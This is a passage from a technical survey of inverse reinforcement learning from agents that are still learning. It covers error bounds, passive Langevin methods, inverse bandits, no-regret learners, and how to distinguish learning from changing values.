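The final policy of an agent that has finished learning doesn't reveal the sign of its reward weights. If the weights (2, 3) for the two fruits give a zero gradient there, so do (−2, −3), because the gradient is zero at the worst policy as well as the best. Weights of zero also give a zero gradient. Pirotta and Restelli rule out these alternatives by requiring weights that are not negative and sum to one, which gives (0.4, 0.6), but the observer must already know that neither fruit is bad. The updates of an agent that is still learning reveal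 the sign because they move toward higher reward, and they also reveal the scale if the step size is known.

With $q$ features, the zero gradient determines the ratios only if the Jacobian gives $q - 1$ independent equations, so the policy needs at least $q - 1$ parameters. A year later, in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli dropped the hand-picked features and constructed a space of rewards that make the gradient vanish. From this space they chose the reward that most heavily penalizes departures from the expert's policy.

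The condition suits experts whose best policy is a compromise, like the robot's. It is wrong for the soft-optimal expert on the floor and mud squares, which goes right 87% of the time and could still increase its ordinary return by going right more often. For a Boltzmann expert that almost always goes right, every feature's slope is close to zero, so almost any weights satisfy the condition.

The method can give a badly wrong answer when applied to an agent that is still learning, because it looks for a reward under which the agent would have no reason to change its policy. At the robot's first step, the Jacobian is (1, 2), so the weights with the smallest gradient are (1, 0). These weights give pears no value, even though the robot is about to change its policy mainly to get more pears.

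### How sampling errors affect the weights

Ramponi and colleagues prove two bounds on the error of LOGEL. In the first, the observer knows the policies and step sizes exactly but estimates each Jacobian from $n$ episodes. With high probability,

$$\|\omega - \hat\omega\| \le O\left(\frac{M}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{dq\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(dq)}{m}} + \sqrt{dq}\right)\right)$$

Here $M$ limits the size of the Jacobians, and $\delta$ is part of the accepted chance that the bound fails. The number $\lambda$ is a floor under the square of the *smallest singular value* of all the estimated Jacobians stacked together. This value measures how strongly the steps respond to a change in the weights, in the direction where they respond least. (The proof averages over steps, so $\lambda$ doesn't grow merely because there are more of them.)

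The robot example shows why the smallest singular value matters. For the Jacobians (1, 2) and (2, 1), that value is 1. If the observer misreads the second movement as 0.71 instead of 0.70, the inferred weights are (2.07, 2.97) instead of (2, 3). If the second Jacobian is (1, 2.1) instead, the smallest singular value drops to about 0.03. The correct second movement is then 0.83, and misreading it as 0.84 gives weights of (0, 4). A learner that changes slowly produces many nearly identical Jacobians like these.

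Quadrupling the number of episodes per policy halves the bound. Adding steps helps much less, because $m$ appears in only one of the two terms in the large brackets. With five parameters, five features and a single step, that term is 1.8 and the other is 5. Read literally, the expression implies that infinitely many steps would lower the bound by only about a quarter, unless the later steps also raised $\lambda$.

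The remaining term reflects a real bias. Suppose one feature has a true slope of 1, and the observer's estimates of it have a variance of 0.25 around that value. Least squares divides by the average *square* of the estimates, which is 1.25, so the recovered weight tends to 80% of the true one. Observing more steps narrows the spread around 80% but doesn't remove the bias. Using four times as many episodes per policy would cut the variance to about 0.06 and raise the weight to 94%.

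Ramponi and colleagues report that this bias had no visible effect in a simulation whose learner actually followed the gradient. But they normalized the true and recovered weights before comparing them, which hides any shrinkage common to all the weights. Their result therefore suggests only that the bias has little effect on the ratios between the weights.

The second bound is for an observer who has to estimate the policies as well, by behavioral cloning. It covers a single step of known size between two policies that choose actions from a bell curve:

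$$\|\omega - \hat\omega\| \le O\left(\frac{M + M_S^2 M_R}{\sigma_{\min}(\nabla\psi)}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n\eta}}\right)$$

$M_S$ and $M_R$ limit the size of the state and reward features, and $\sigma_{\min}(\nabla\psi)$ is the smallest singular value of the single Jacobian. The new quantity $\eta$ is small when the states in the episodes vary too little for cloning to work well. The error again falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Neither bound covers the most realistic use of LOGEL, where there are many steps and the observer has to clone the policies and estimate the step sizes along with the weights.

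### Gradients from agents the observer does not control

LOGEL depends on a good choice of features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) draws on an earlier paper to present a method that needs no features. The method recovers the expected return $R(\theta)$ as a function of the policy parameters, rather than a reward for each state and action.

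The observer watches a series of agents that all climb the same $R$ with noisy gradient steps. Each starts from a random point, runs for a while and gives way to the next. The observer has to see their parameters $\theta_k$ after every step and know the probability density $p_0$ of the starting points. It can't ask for a gradient at a place of its choosing, which is why the method is called *passive*. It keeps a moving point $x_k$ of its own in the space of policies. In one version, leaving out the restarts, this point follows

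$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{K(\theta_k - x_k)}{2\,p_0(x_k)}\,(\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k) + \sqrt{\mu}\,n_k$$

The agent's step, $\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k$, pushes the point $x_k$ uphill. The weight $K$ is large when the agent is close to $x_k$ and almost zero when it is far away, where its gradient is a poor guide to the slope at $x_k$. Dividing by $p_0$ corrects for agents being more common in some regions than in others. The random noise $n_k$, scaled by the observer's step size $\mu$, keeps the point from settling on the nearest peak.

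A point that drifts uphill under this much noise eventually visits each policy $x$ in proportion to $\exp(\beta R(x))$, where $\beta$ is the agents' step size divided by $\mu$. The observer records how often the point visits each policy and takes the logarithm of these frequencies. If the point visits one policy 7.4 times as often as another, the first has the higher return by $2/\beta$, since $\ln 7.4 \approx 2$. The observer doesn't know the agents' step size, so it recovers $R$ only up to scale. It also recovers $R$ only up to an added constant, so it still can't detect shaping. Knowing $R$ is enough to find the best policy in the present environment, but not in a changed one.

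Krishnamurthy gives a proof for the limit in which $\mu$ and the width of $K$ go to zero. It requires, among other things, that the agents' points have a positive density everywhere, so that no region goes unobserved. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics*, bound the error after a finite number of steps $k$. The distance between the actual distribution of the point and the ideal one is at most of order

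$$k\mu\sqrt{\mu} + e^{-k\mu}$$

The first term is the accumulated error from moving in discrete steps, which grows with the number of steps. The second is the influence of the starting point, which fades. Ignoring constants, a step size of 0.0001 and 50,000 steps give 0.05 for the first term and 0.007 for the second. Ten times as many steps at the same step size would raise the total to 0.5, so a longer run needs a smaller step. Snow and Krishnamurthy also assume that the average size of the observed gradients never falls below some positive floor. Restarting the agents helps meet this assumption because it keeps supplying gradients from agents that have not yet settled.

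The method needs a lot of data because, in many dimensions, an agent is rarely close to the observer's point, so $K is nearly always close to zero. Krishnamurthy offers a variant that averages over a pool of gradients at each step and doesn't need to know $p_0$. In a simulated problem with two states, two actions and one constraint, the variant ran for 100,000 steps with 50 gradients per step, using five million gradients to estimate a surface over two parameters. The result reproduced the curved ridge where the best policies lie.

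Because the observer's step size stays constant, new gradients always count as much as old ones did, so the method can follow a changing reward. With a shrinking step size, it would gradually stop responding. Krishnamurthy analyzes a reward that jumps at random among a finite set of functions, at times and with probabilities the observer doesn't know. The outcome depends on how the jump rate compares with $\mu$. If the jumps are much rarer than the observer's adjustments, the observer is in effect estimating a single fixed reward. If the two rates are similar, the point drifts uphill on whichever reward is current, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it has time to map one reward before the next jump.

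If the jumps are much more frequent, the observer recovers the average of the rewards, weighted by the share of time each applies. Suppose the agents spend half their time on the reward $R = -(\theta-1)^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 1$, and half on its mirror image, which is highest at $\theta = -1$. The average is $-\theta^2 - 1$, which peaks at $\theta = 0$, a policy that is best under neither reward.

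## Theory: learners known only to do well in the long run

The formulas for soft policy improvement and for gradient steps both require the observer to know the learner's update rule. For a person learning a game, nobody can write that rule down. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can still infer under the much weaker assumption that the learner does well in the long run.

Their simplest case has a single state. The learner chooses among the same options in every round, option $a$ always pays $R(a)$, and the learner sees what it was paid. The observer sees only the choices and must name an estimated reward $R_t$ before each round $t$. (Asking for one estimate at the end instead makes little difference to the results.)

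### Two descriptions of a learner

A no-regret learner has regret of at most $f(T)$ over $T$ rounds, where $f$ grows more slowly than $T$. If $f(T) = \sqrt{T}$, its regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 100, or 0.01 per round on average. This bound does not determine which options the learner tries or when it tries them.

The alternative is a Boltzmann learner whose estimates converge. In round $t$ it follows the Boltzmann policy for $\hat R_t$, its current estimate of the payoffs, at a fixed temperature $\alpha$. Its estimates improve in the sense that

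$$\sum_{t=1}^T \max_a |\hat R_t(a) - R(a)| \le f(T)$$

where $f$ again grows more slowly than $T$.

Neither Boltzmann learners nor no-regret learners are a subset of the other. With payoffs of 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, a Boltzmann learner that knows the payoffs perfectly still picks the worse option 27% of the time, so it isn't a no-regret learner. This helps an observer, because the learner keeps giving evidence about the worse option, while a no-regret learner may give none.

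### Three measures of the observer's error

Abdel Sadek and colleagues score the observer in three ways and add up the errors over all rounds.

- The *best-response distance* is the reward lost by choosing whichever option $R_t$ ranks highest.
- The *KL distance* compares the Boltzmann policy for $R_t$ with the Boltzmann policy for the true reward, so the observer also has to get the strength of each preference about right.
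- The *largest error* is the biggest gap between $R_t(a)$ and $R(a)$ for any option. Since no observer can detect an added constant, they fix the sum of the payoffs in their positive results.

The observer succeeds if the total error grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average error shrinks to zero.

| Error measure | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner with converging estimates |
|---|---|---|
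| Best-response distance | Proved | Conjectured |
| KL distance | Impossible | Conjectured |
| Largest error | Impossible | Proved |

They give the same verdicts for one state and for several.

### Why the size of a preference is out of reach

The impossibility proof needs only two options and a learner that chooses option 1 in every round. This learner has no regret if the payoffs are 1 and 0, or if both are ½. The observer sees the same record in both cases, so it must give the same estimates. The best compromise is 0.75 and 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 whichever reward is the true one. Over $T$ rounds, the total error is therefore at least $T/4$ under one of the two rewards, so a longer record doesn't help. Requiring the payoffs to sum to one doesn't help either, because both pairs already do.

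The KL distance fails for the same reason. At a temperature of 1, the two rewards imply choosing option 1 in 73% and 50% of rounds, respectively, and no single policy is close to both. With more options, the same argument applies to the rewards $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ and $(1/|A|, \dots, 1/|A|)$, where $|A|$ is the number of options.

This learner arguably never learns anything, but it meets the definition because the definition requires low regret only under the actual reward. It happened to choose option 1 and would do very badly if option 2 were better. Requiring low regret under every possible reward still wouldn't let an observer infer how much better one option is than another. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) considers a learner that chooses at random for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds and then sticks with the option that has the best average so far.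 With $T = 10{,}000$, it explores for about 464 rounds. Its regret is at most of order $T^{2/3}$ whatever the payoffs are, so it meets even the stricter requirement. Its choices show which option did best, but not by how much, because the length of its exploration was fixed in advance.

### Copying the learner's last choice

For the best-response distance, a very simple rule is enough. The observer gives a reward of 1 to the option the learner chose in the previous round and 0 to all the others. The observer's top choice is then always the learner's choice from one round earlier, so the observer's losses are the learner's losses with a delay. The first guess has nothing to go on and costs at most 1 if the payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The total is therefore at most

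$$1 + f(T)$$

or 101 in the example with $\sqrt{T}$ and 10,000 rounds.

An observer who wants a single estimate of the best option at the end can name the one the learner chose most often. The learner chose it in at least a fraction $1/|A|$ of the rounds, so if it were much worse than the best option, the regret would exceed $f(T)$. With two options and a regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds, the most-chosen option is worse than the best by at most 0.02 per round.

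This guarantee holds, but its goal is weak. The observer identifies the learner's favorite option but not its second choice. In the film example from the introduction, the service would learn to offer thrillers but would have no basis for choosing a replacement if it ran out of them.

With several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply the rule separately in each state and claim a bound of $|S| + f(T)$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The $|S|$ term is meant to cover one uninformed guess per state. They carry over the one-state proof without spelling out the steps, and it fails if a wrong guess can't be undone. Suppose the first choice is between two rooms with no way out, one that gives a reward of 1 in every round and one that gives nothing. A learner that enters the good room has no regret, so the bound for these three states is 3. But the observer has to guess before seeing the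 learner's choice, and an observer who enters the wrong room loses almost $T$.

### Averaging the choices of a Boltzmann learner

Let $p_t(a)$ be the share of the rounds before $t$ in which a Boltzmann learner chose option $a$. The estimator of Abdel Sadek and colleagues treats these shares as if they came from one fixed Boltzmann policy:

$$R_t(a) = \alpha\Big(\ln p_t(a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'}\ln p_t(a')\Big)$$

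The sum makes the estimated payoffs add up to zero. With two options and a temperature of 1, shares of 70% and 30% imply a payoff difference of $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85. Apart from the constant, the formula is the same as for a soft-optimal expert with $\gamma = 0$, applied to the average of a policy that changed throughout learning.

They prove that with probability $1 - \epsilon$, in every round after the learner has tried each option at least once,

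$$\max_a |R_t(a) - R(a)| \le \frac{1}{\kappa_t}\left(2\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|A|(T-1)/\epsilon)}{t-1}} + \frac{f(t-1)}{t-1}\right)$$

The square-root term accounts for sampling noise in the shares, and the other term accounts for the learner's mistakes about the payoffs, which carry over to the observer's estimates. If $f$ grows like a square root, both terms shrink at about the same rate.

The number $\kappa_t$ is the rarest option's share or its probability under the true Boltzmann policy, whichever is lower. With 10,000 rounds, payoffs of 1 and 0, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $f(t) = \sqrt{t}$, the worse option has a probability of 27% at a temperature of 1, and the bound is 0.42. At a temperature of 0.2, its probability drops to 0.7% and the bound rises to 4.6, which is useless for payoffs between 0 and 1.

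The bound is pessimistic here, because once the learner knows the payoffs, sampling noise shifts the estimated difference by only about 0.02 at either temperature. But the dependence on the rarest option remains. At a temperature of 0.1, a learner that knows the payoffs picks the worse option about once in 22,000 rounds. A record of 10,000 rounds probably wouldn't contain that choice, and the estimator would then have to take the logarithm of zero.

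This also explains the conjectures in the table. With a single state, if the largest error is small, the error is also small by the other two measures, so the proved result already gives some guarantee for both once the learner has tried every option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a better guarantee, a total KL distance of order $\sqrt{|A|T}/\alpha$, which does not depend on the rarest option.

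None of these estimators uses the direction in which the learner changes. The copying rule uses only the last choice. The averaging estimator uses overall shares, so shuffling the record would not change its answer. Early learning can also bias its estimate. Suppose a learner with a temperature of 1 chooses between payoffs of 1 and 0 at random for 1,000 rounds, then discovers the payoffs and behaves accordingly for 9,000. It chooses the better option 71% of the time overall, so the observer infers a payoff difference of 0.89. Dropping the first 1,000 rounds would give the correct answer of 1.

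### When the length of exploration depends on the payoffs

Guo and colleagues show that a learner's exploration can be evidence about rewards if the observer knows the learner's algorithm. In their *inverse bandit problem*, the learner repeatedly chooses among $K$ options with random payoffs between 0 and 1, and the observer tries to recover each option's average payoff from the choices alone. (A bandit, named after the slot machine, is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs.) The observer is allowed to know the best option's average payoff, but not which option that is. Without knowing that payoff, the observer can recover the gaps between the options' average payoffs but not the averages themselves.

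They begin with a limit that applies to every algorithm and every estimator. Let $\mathbb{E}[N_i]$ be the expected number of times the learner tries an inferior option $i$. For payoffs of 0 or 1 with averages not too close to either end, any environment has a near twin, and in at least one of the two the observer's expected error for option $i$ is at least

$$\frac{1}{16}\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[N_i]}},\, 1\right)$$

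The twin environments differ only in the average payoff of option $i$, by an amount too small to detect in that many tries. The learner can't tell which one it is in, so an observer can't work it out from the learner's choices. The limit holds even if the observer also sees the payoffs.

A learner that avoids bad options therefore gives an observer little information about the rewards. Efficient algorithms try an inferior option a number of times proportional to $\ln T$. Halving the limit takes four times as many tries, which requires raising $T$ to the fourth power, for example from 10,000 rounds to $10^{16}$.

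To get close to this limit, Guo and colleagues use two standard algorithms. An *upper-confidence* learner gives each option an index, which is its average payoff so far plus an exploration bonus, and chooses the option with the highest index. After $N$ tries the bonus is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{N}}$$

An option the learner has seldom tried has a large bonus and gets another chance.

The observer can't see the average payoffs but can calculate the bonuses. Just before the learner tries the worse option for the last time, that option must have the higher index (average payoff plus bonus). Soon afterward the learner returns to the better option, so the better option's index must now be higher. The indices are about equal at this switch, so the better option's lead in average payoff is about the same as the worse option's lead in bonus.

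Suppose that $T = 10{,}000$ and the learner tried the worse of two options 460 times, the last time close to the end. Since $2\ln T = 18.42$, the bonuses are:

- worse option: $\sqrt{18.42/460} = 0.200$
- better option: $\sqrt{18.42/9{,}540} = 0.044$

The gap in payoff is therefore about 0.156. The average of 460 payoffs of 0 or 1 also varies by chance, with a standard error of up to 0.023.

If the learner's true bonus was only half as large, the same record implies a gap of 0.078. An observer who doesn't know the size of the bonus can therefore recover the gaps only up to a common factor. With three options, the observer can still tell, for example, that the third option's gap is twice the second's.

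An *elimination* learner instead tries all its remaining options in turn. It drops an option when that option's average falls short of the best average by twice the confidence width, which Guo and colleagues calculate with the same formula as the bonus. If the learner drops an option after 460 tries, the gap is about $2 \times 0.200 = 0.400$.

So 460 tries can indicate a gap of 0.156 or 0.400, depending on the algorithm. They could also fit almost any gap if the learner had planned from the start to alternate between the two options for 920 rounds and then commit to the better one. That learner would produce exactly the same record as the elimination learner. Guo and colleagues also considered an observer who knows only that the number of tries is proportional to $\ln T$ divided by the square of the gap. Without the constant, the observer's estimate of the gap stays wrong by some factor however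 long the record gets.

For the two known algorithms, they prove that the expected error is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\mathbb{E}[N_i]\sqrt{K})}{\mathbb{E}[N_i]}}$$

which matches the lower limit apart from the logarithm. In simulations with an upper-confidence learner and two options, they enlarged the bonus to make the learner explore more. The observer's mean squared error was roughly inversely proportional to the learner's regret. They also simulated a laboratory that searches for the best way to charge a battery, with lifetimes based on real experiments and physical models. The observer saw only which of 20 charging protocols the algorithm tested, in what order, and its lifetime estimates improved as the search went on.

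None of this contradicts the impossibility proof, which relies on a learner that never tries option 2. An upper-confidence learner tries every option, because an untried one has an infinite bonus. Over 10,000 rounds with the proof's two rewards and fixed payoffs, it tries the worse option about 17 times if the options yield 1 and 0, and each option 5,000 times if both yield ½. The observer can use these counts to tell the two rewards apart.

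These estimates depend on learning in a limited way, through how much exploration the learner needed before it gave up on an option. The elimination estimate uses only the number of tries, so shuffling the record would not change it either. The upper-confidence estimate uses the order only to find how often the learner had tried the better option by the last switch.

### An algorithm that is only roughly known

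Petriconi and colleagues try to recover the learner's beliefs about the payoffs, and they relax the requirement that the observer know the exact algorithm. In their reference algorithm, the learner's uncertainty about an option depends on how often it has tried each option, not on the payoffs it received. An observer who knows the learner's starting uncertainty and the noise in the payoffs can therefore calculate its current uncertainty.

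Suppose a learner chooses option 1 with probability 80%, and its uncertainty is 0.1 for option 1 and 0.2 for option 2. One version of the reference algorithm converts probabilities into distances on a bell curve, where 80% and 20% lie 0.84 standard deviations above and below the middle. The believed difference in payoff is then $0.84 \times 0.1 + 0.84 \times 0.2$, or about 0.25.

The real learner may follow a different algorithm from the reference. Petriconi and colleagues let its choice probabilities differ from the reference's by up to $\varepsilon$ and its beliefs by up to $\tilde\varepsilon$, given the same history. The observer's average error is then at most $\tilde\varepsilon$ plus a term proportional to $\varepsilon$ that shrinks as the record grows. Thompson sampling, for example, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one. If it starts from the same beliefs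 as the reference, $\tilde\varepsilon = 0$, because it updates them in the same way.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the average includes every round and counts the error as zero in rounds where the learner no longer explores. In the simulations, the error in the rounds that mattered leveled off while the overall average kept falling. The observer also needs the choice probabilities, which it cannot estimate well from a single choice. In one simulation, the learner therefore kept its policy fixed for batches of 500 to 2,000 rounds.

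### Paying the learner to reveal its preferences

An observer who knows nothing about the algorithm can still make progress by intervening. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a robot helps a person who is still learning the payoffs. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the observer adds payments to the learner's rewards.

Suppose the options are worth 0.8 and 0.5 to the learner. The observer starts by paying the learner 1 for choosing either. Whenever the learner chooses an option, the observer slightly lowers the payment for it and raises the payment for the other, so the two still average 1. If the payments reach 0.85 and 1.15, both options bring the learner 1.65, so it has no reason to prefer either. The difference in payments, 0.30, then equals the difference in value. Zhang and colleagues prove that the payments, averaged over all rounds,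 approach these amounts for any no-regret learner.

The averaging is necessary because no-regret learners can be slow to respond. A learner that has so far done better than any fixed option can ignore a new payment for a long time and still have low regret, so the simpler plan of raising the payment for option 2 until the learner switches can fail.

The learner from the impossibility proof no longer qualifies, because it doesn't have low regret under every payment scheme. If the options are worth ½ each, any extra payment for option 2 makes always choosing option 1 worse than always choosing option 2, but if they are worth 1 and 0, the extra payment has to exceed 1. A learner with low regret under every payment scheme must therefore respond differently in the two cases. Auctions produce some of this variation in payoffs without an experimenter, because rival bids keep changing what a given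 bid would earn. Economists have used bidders' regret to estimate what the bidders value.

If the learner's regret is at most $C\sqrt{T}$, an observer who can pay the learner still needs at least $C^2/(4\varepsilon^2)$ rounds to recover the values to a precision of $\varepsilon$, whatever method it uses. For $C = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 2,500 rounds. The observer in the example also pays about 1 per round, which is as much as the most valuable option could be worth.

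For a single learner with $m$ options, the number of rounds that Zhang and colleagues' method needs grows with $m^3$. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, reduce this to linear growth in $m$ and extend the approach to games with several stages, in which the observer sees only how each round turned out. But they also assume that the observer can send the learner signals and that the learner learns separately under each one, so it starts with no history when it receives a new signal.

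## Theory: telling learning apart from changing values

All the methods so far assume that the learner pursues one reward throughout, though Krishnamurthy's is a partial exception because it can track a reward that jumps. But people's tastes change, and developers sometimes alter an artificial agent's reward. When an agent's policy changes, it may be learning how to get more of the same reward, or it may have already known how and switched to a different reward.

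### A competent agent with drifting values fits every record

Take any learning trajectory $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$ in which no action ever has a probability of zero, and suppose that the agent's reward at time $k$ is

$$r_k(s,a) = \alpha\ln\pi_k(a|s)$$

Under this reward, $\pi_k$ is exactly soft-optimal. Cao and colleagues' formula for a soft-optimal expert's rewards gives this reward when every state has value zero.

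An agent with these rewards never learns anything. It is fully competent at every moment, and only its values change. It doesn't matter whether the agent foresees the changes, because the states will still be worth zero under its later rewards.

In the two squares of floor and mud, the first improvement took the learner with a temperature of 0.5 from choosing at random to going right 97% of the time on the floor and 91% in the mud. The learner may have discovered the penalty for mud, or its values may have changed. An agent that had always understood the squares would behave the same way if it began with a reward of −0.35 for every move and then came to dislike going left. Its new rewards would be −1.72 for going left and −0.02 for going right on the floor, and −1.20 and −0.05 in the mud.

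Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the logarithm of a policy a trivial estimator of the reward because it fits any single policy perfectly but generally differs from the true reward. The drifting account applies this estimator at each step. Jacq and colleagues make better use of it by starting their search for a reward from the logarithm of the last policy they observe, then adjusting it to fit the earlier improvements. The starting point would be correct up to shaping if the learner had finished learning.

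### A fixed reward can fit every record too

An observer can also assume the reward stays fixed and attribute every change in behavior to how the agent pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward and a *planner*, the procedure that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and errors. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. To prove this, they choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is.

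The theorem concerns a single policy, but it also covers learners if the state includes everything that has happened so far, because a learner's whole history is then one policy. The record from the two squares therefore fits both a learner who is getting better at pursuing the true reward and an agent with the opposite reward, who wants to be in the mud but keeps getting worse at staying there.

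Most people would reject the second explanation as far-fetched, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't justify rejecting it. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of the reward, and reversing it again inside the planner, makes the program only slightly longer, so the true reward and its opposite are about equally simple.

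There are also degenerate explanations. One combines a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. In any explanation, running the planner on the reward produces the agent's policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into the degenerate explanation. The degenerate explanation is therefore almost as short as the shortest one.

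This argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, because one could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation a person would find sensible is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, and they support this with examples of how complicated human biases are.

Watching the agent in more environments can remove the ambiguity due to shaping, but it doesn't necessarily remove this one. If the observer acts without any assumption about the planner, then whatever policy it adopts, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which observation can't supply. For an agent that learns, an assumed learning rule is one such assumption.

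### What an assumed learning rule makes testable

Suppose the observer assumes soft policy improvement and knows the policies exactly. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, a reward consists of $|S||A|$ numbers. Shaping leaves $|S|$ of them free, so the observer has to find

$$|S||A| - |S| = |S|(|A|-1)$$

A policy has as many independent probabilities as the reward has free numbers, so the first improvement supplies exactly as many equations as there are unknowns. If the reward stays the same, each later improvement adds that many equations but no new unknowns, so the added equations serve as checks. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward has 30 free numbers, and every improvement after the first gives 30 checks.

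These checks are predictions of the learner's next policy. In the two-square example, the observer infers a reward that is correct up to shaping from the first improvement, then uses it to predict the next one. The learner should go right 88% of the time on the floor and 87% in the mud, down from 97% and 91%. These drops correct its earlier overshoot, but an observer without a learning rule might think the learner's values had changed.

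If the third policy doesn't match, the observer knows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. The reward may have changed, the learner may follow another rule, or the observer may have the wrong temperature, discount factor or transition probabilities. The observer can always keep the assumed rule by letting the reward change, since a new reward at every step has 30 free numbers to satisfy 30 equations. An experimenter who wrote the learner's code knows the rule, so they can attribute the mismatch to the reward.

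Passing the check is evidence for a fixed reward, even though the drifting-reward account also fits. The drifting account needs 30 new numbers at every step, and they would have to match, by coincidence, what a learner with a fixed reward would do. The fixed-reward account predicted those numbers and could have been wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection to simplicity applies when any planner is allowed, so it doesn't apply to this comparison between two fully specified models.

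With sampled episodes, no check passes exactly. Jacq and colleagues fit one common reward to all the improvements, and the remaining mismatch combines sampling error with the effects of an incorrect rule and any change in the reward. Before attributing the mismatch to the rule or the reward, an observer would have to work out how much of it sampling alone could produce.

### A reversal and three ways to explain it

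Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between options A and B, and its choices don't affect later rounds. Its log-odds of choosing A are 0, 0.5, 1.0 and then 0.5, so it chooses A 50%, 62%, 73% and then 62% of the time. The observer assumes the proportional update with $\lambda = 1$, under which each step adds A's payoff advantage over B to the log-odds.

The first two steps both imply that A is better by 0.5. The log-odds should therefore rise to 1.5, which means choosing A 82% of the time. Instead they fall, and no fixed advantage fits all three steps. The following accounts do fit:

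| Account | A's advantage over B |
|---|---|
| Proportional learner whose reward changes | 0.5 for two steps, then −0.5 |
| Competent agent with drifting values, temperature 1 | 0, then 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5 |
| Proportional learner with a fixed reward and noisy payoffs | 0.2 throughout |

The first two accounts both involve changing values, but only in the first does the agent ever value B more than A.

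In the third account, A gives a reward of 1 in 60% of tries and B does so in 40%, but the learner doesn't know this. Before each update it tries each option twice and uses the average rewards in place of the true ones. The log-odds then rise by 0.5 in about 35% of updates and fall by 0.5 in about 15%. In this account the reversal was bad luck. For example, A may have given no reward in two tries while B gave one.

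This becomes less plausible as more experience goes into each update. With 100 tries of each option, the estimated advantage would have a standard error of about 0.07, so an estimate of −0.5 would be ten standard errors too low. The observer would then have to give up either the assumption of a fixed reward or the assumed learning rule.

### Evidence beyond the policies

An observer who also sees the payoffs can test the third account, the proportional learner with noisy payoffs. Under that account, the log-odds should fall only after B has given a higher payoff than A. If they fell just after A had given two payoffs and B none, the account can't be the explanation. Drifting values could still explain the fall, because they need not be connected to the payoffs.

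Behavior that changes in response to payoffs doesn't prove that the agent is learning, though, because outcomes can also change what someone wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mentions a person who no longer wants breakfast because they have just eaten it. Someone who stops choosing an option after a good outcome may have had enough of it, but if the outcome was bad, they have more likely learned something.

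Another test is to change what the agent knows without changing what it receives. Suppose an experimenter puts up a sign on the floor that states the cost of entering the mud. A learner who can read and didn't know the cost should start avoiding the mud at once, before any further visit. An agent that already understood the squares should carry on as before. (Psychologists have done experiments of this kind with animals, and have also done the reverse, changing the worth of an outcome while leaving the animal's knowledge alone.)

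Moving the agent to a new environment is a harder test of the drifting account. Under the rewards $r_k = \alpha\ln\pi_k$, every state is worth zero, so where a move leads has no effect on the agent's choices. If a wall is built between the mud and the floor, this agent will still go left from the floor 3% of the time, and once in the mud it will push against the wall 91% of the time. An agent that has the true reward and knows about the wall would almost never enter the mud. If it started there, it would move at random, because no move could help.

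This test rules out one version of the drifting account, but not all of them. An observer can add a different shaping function to each $r_k$, and some of the resulting rewards predict the same response to the wall as the true reward does. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments by Todd and Wolpin and by Lee and colleagues, in which a model estimated from a control group accurately predicted how a treatment group's behavior would change. These results suggest that the inferred preferences carry over to new conditions. A failure would again not show whether the preferences or another part of the model was wrong.

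An observer can also assume a limit on how fast values drift. In the two squares example, the drifting agent's preference for right over left on the floor has to grow from 0 to 1.7 in one step. If preferences can't shift by more than 0.1 per step, the observer can rule out drift. But the limit doesn't rule out drift when a learner improves by only 0.1 at a time, and the observer has to justify the limit with something other than the record.

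Limiting the *number* of changes can work even for a slow learner. With 10 states, 4 actions and ten improvements, there are 300 equations. If the reward changed at most once, the observer has to find two rewards of 30 numbers each and the time of the change. That leaves about 240 equations to check the answer against.

### When the observer knows the times of change

The problem becomes much easier if someone tells the observer when the reward changed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) gives the example of a "greedy snake", an agent that moves around a 48-by-48 grid in which one square has a reward. When the snake reaches that square, the reward moves to another square at random. Each step has a 10% chance of going in a random direction, but the snake already knows how to reach the reward, so the changes in its behavior come from the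 changing reward and not from learning.

Zhu and colleagues start from a method by Ng and Russell that looks for a reward under which the expert's actions beat the alternatives by as much as possible. A penalty favors rewards that are zero in most states. The problem is *convex*, so a standard solver can find the best solution without getting stuck at one that is better only than nearby solutions.

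This method is likely to return a reward of zero everywhere if it is applied to the snake's whole record, because the snake may go left through a square on one occasion and right on another. Zhu and colleagues therefore split the record wherever the reward changed. Within each segment, they require the snake's actions to be optimal only in the squares it visited. The method found every reward location in a record of 2,022 actions and 48 reward changes, and its predicted actions matched 94% of those observed.

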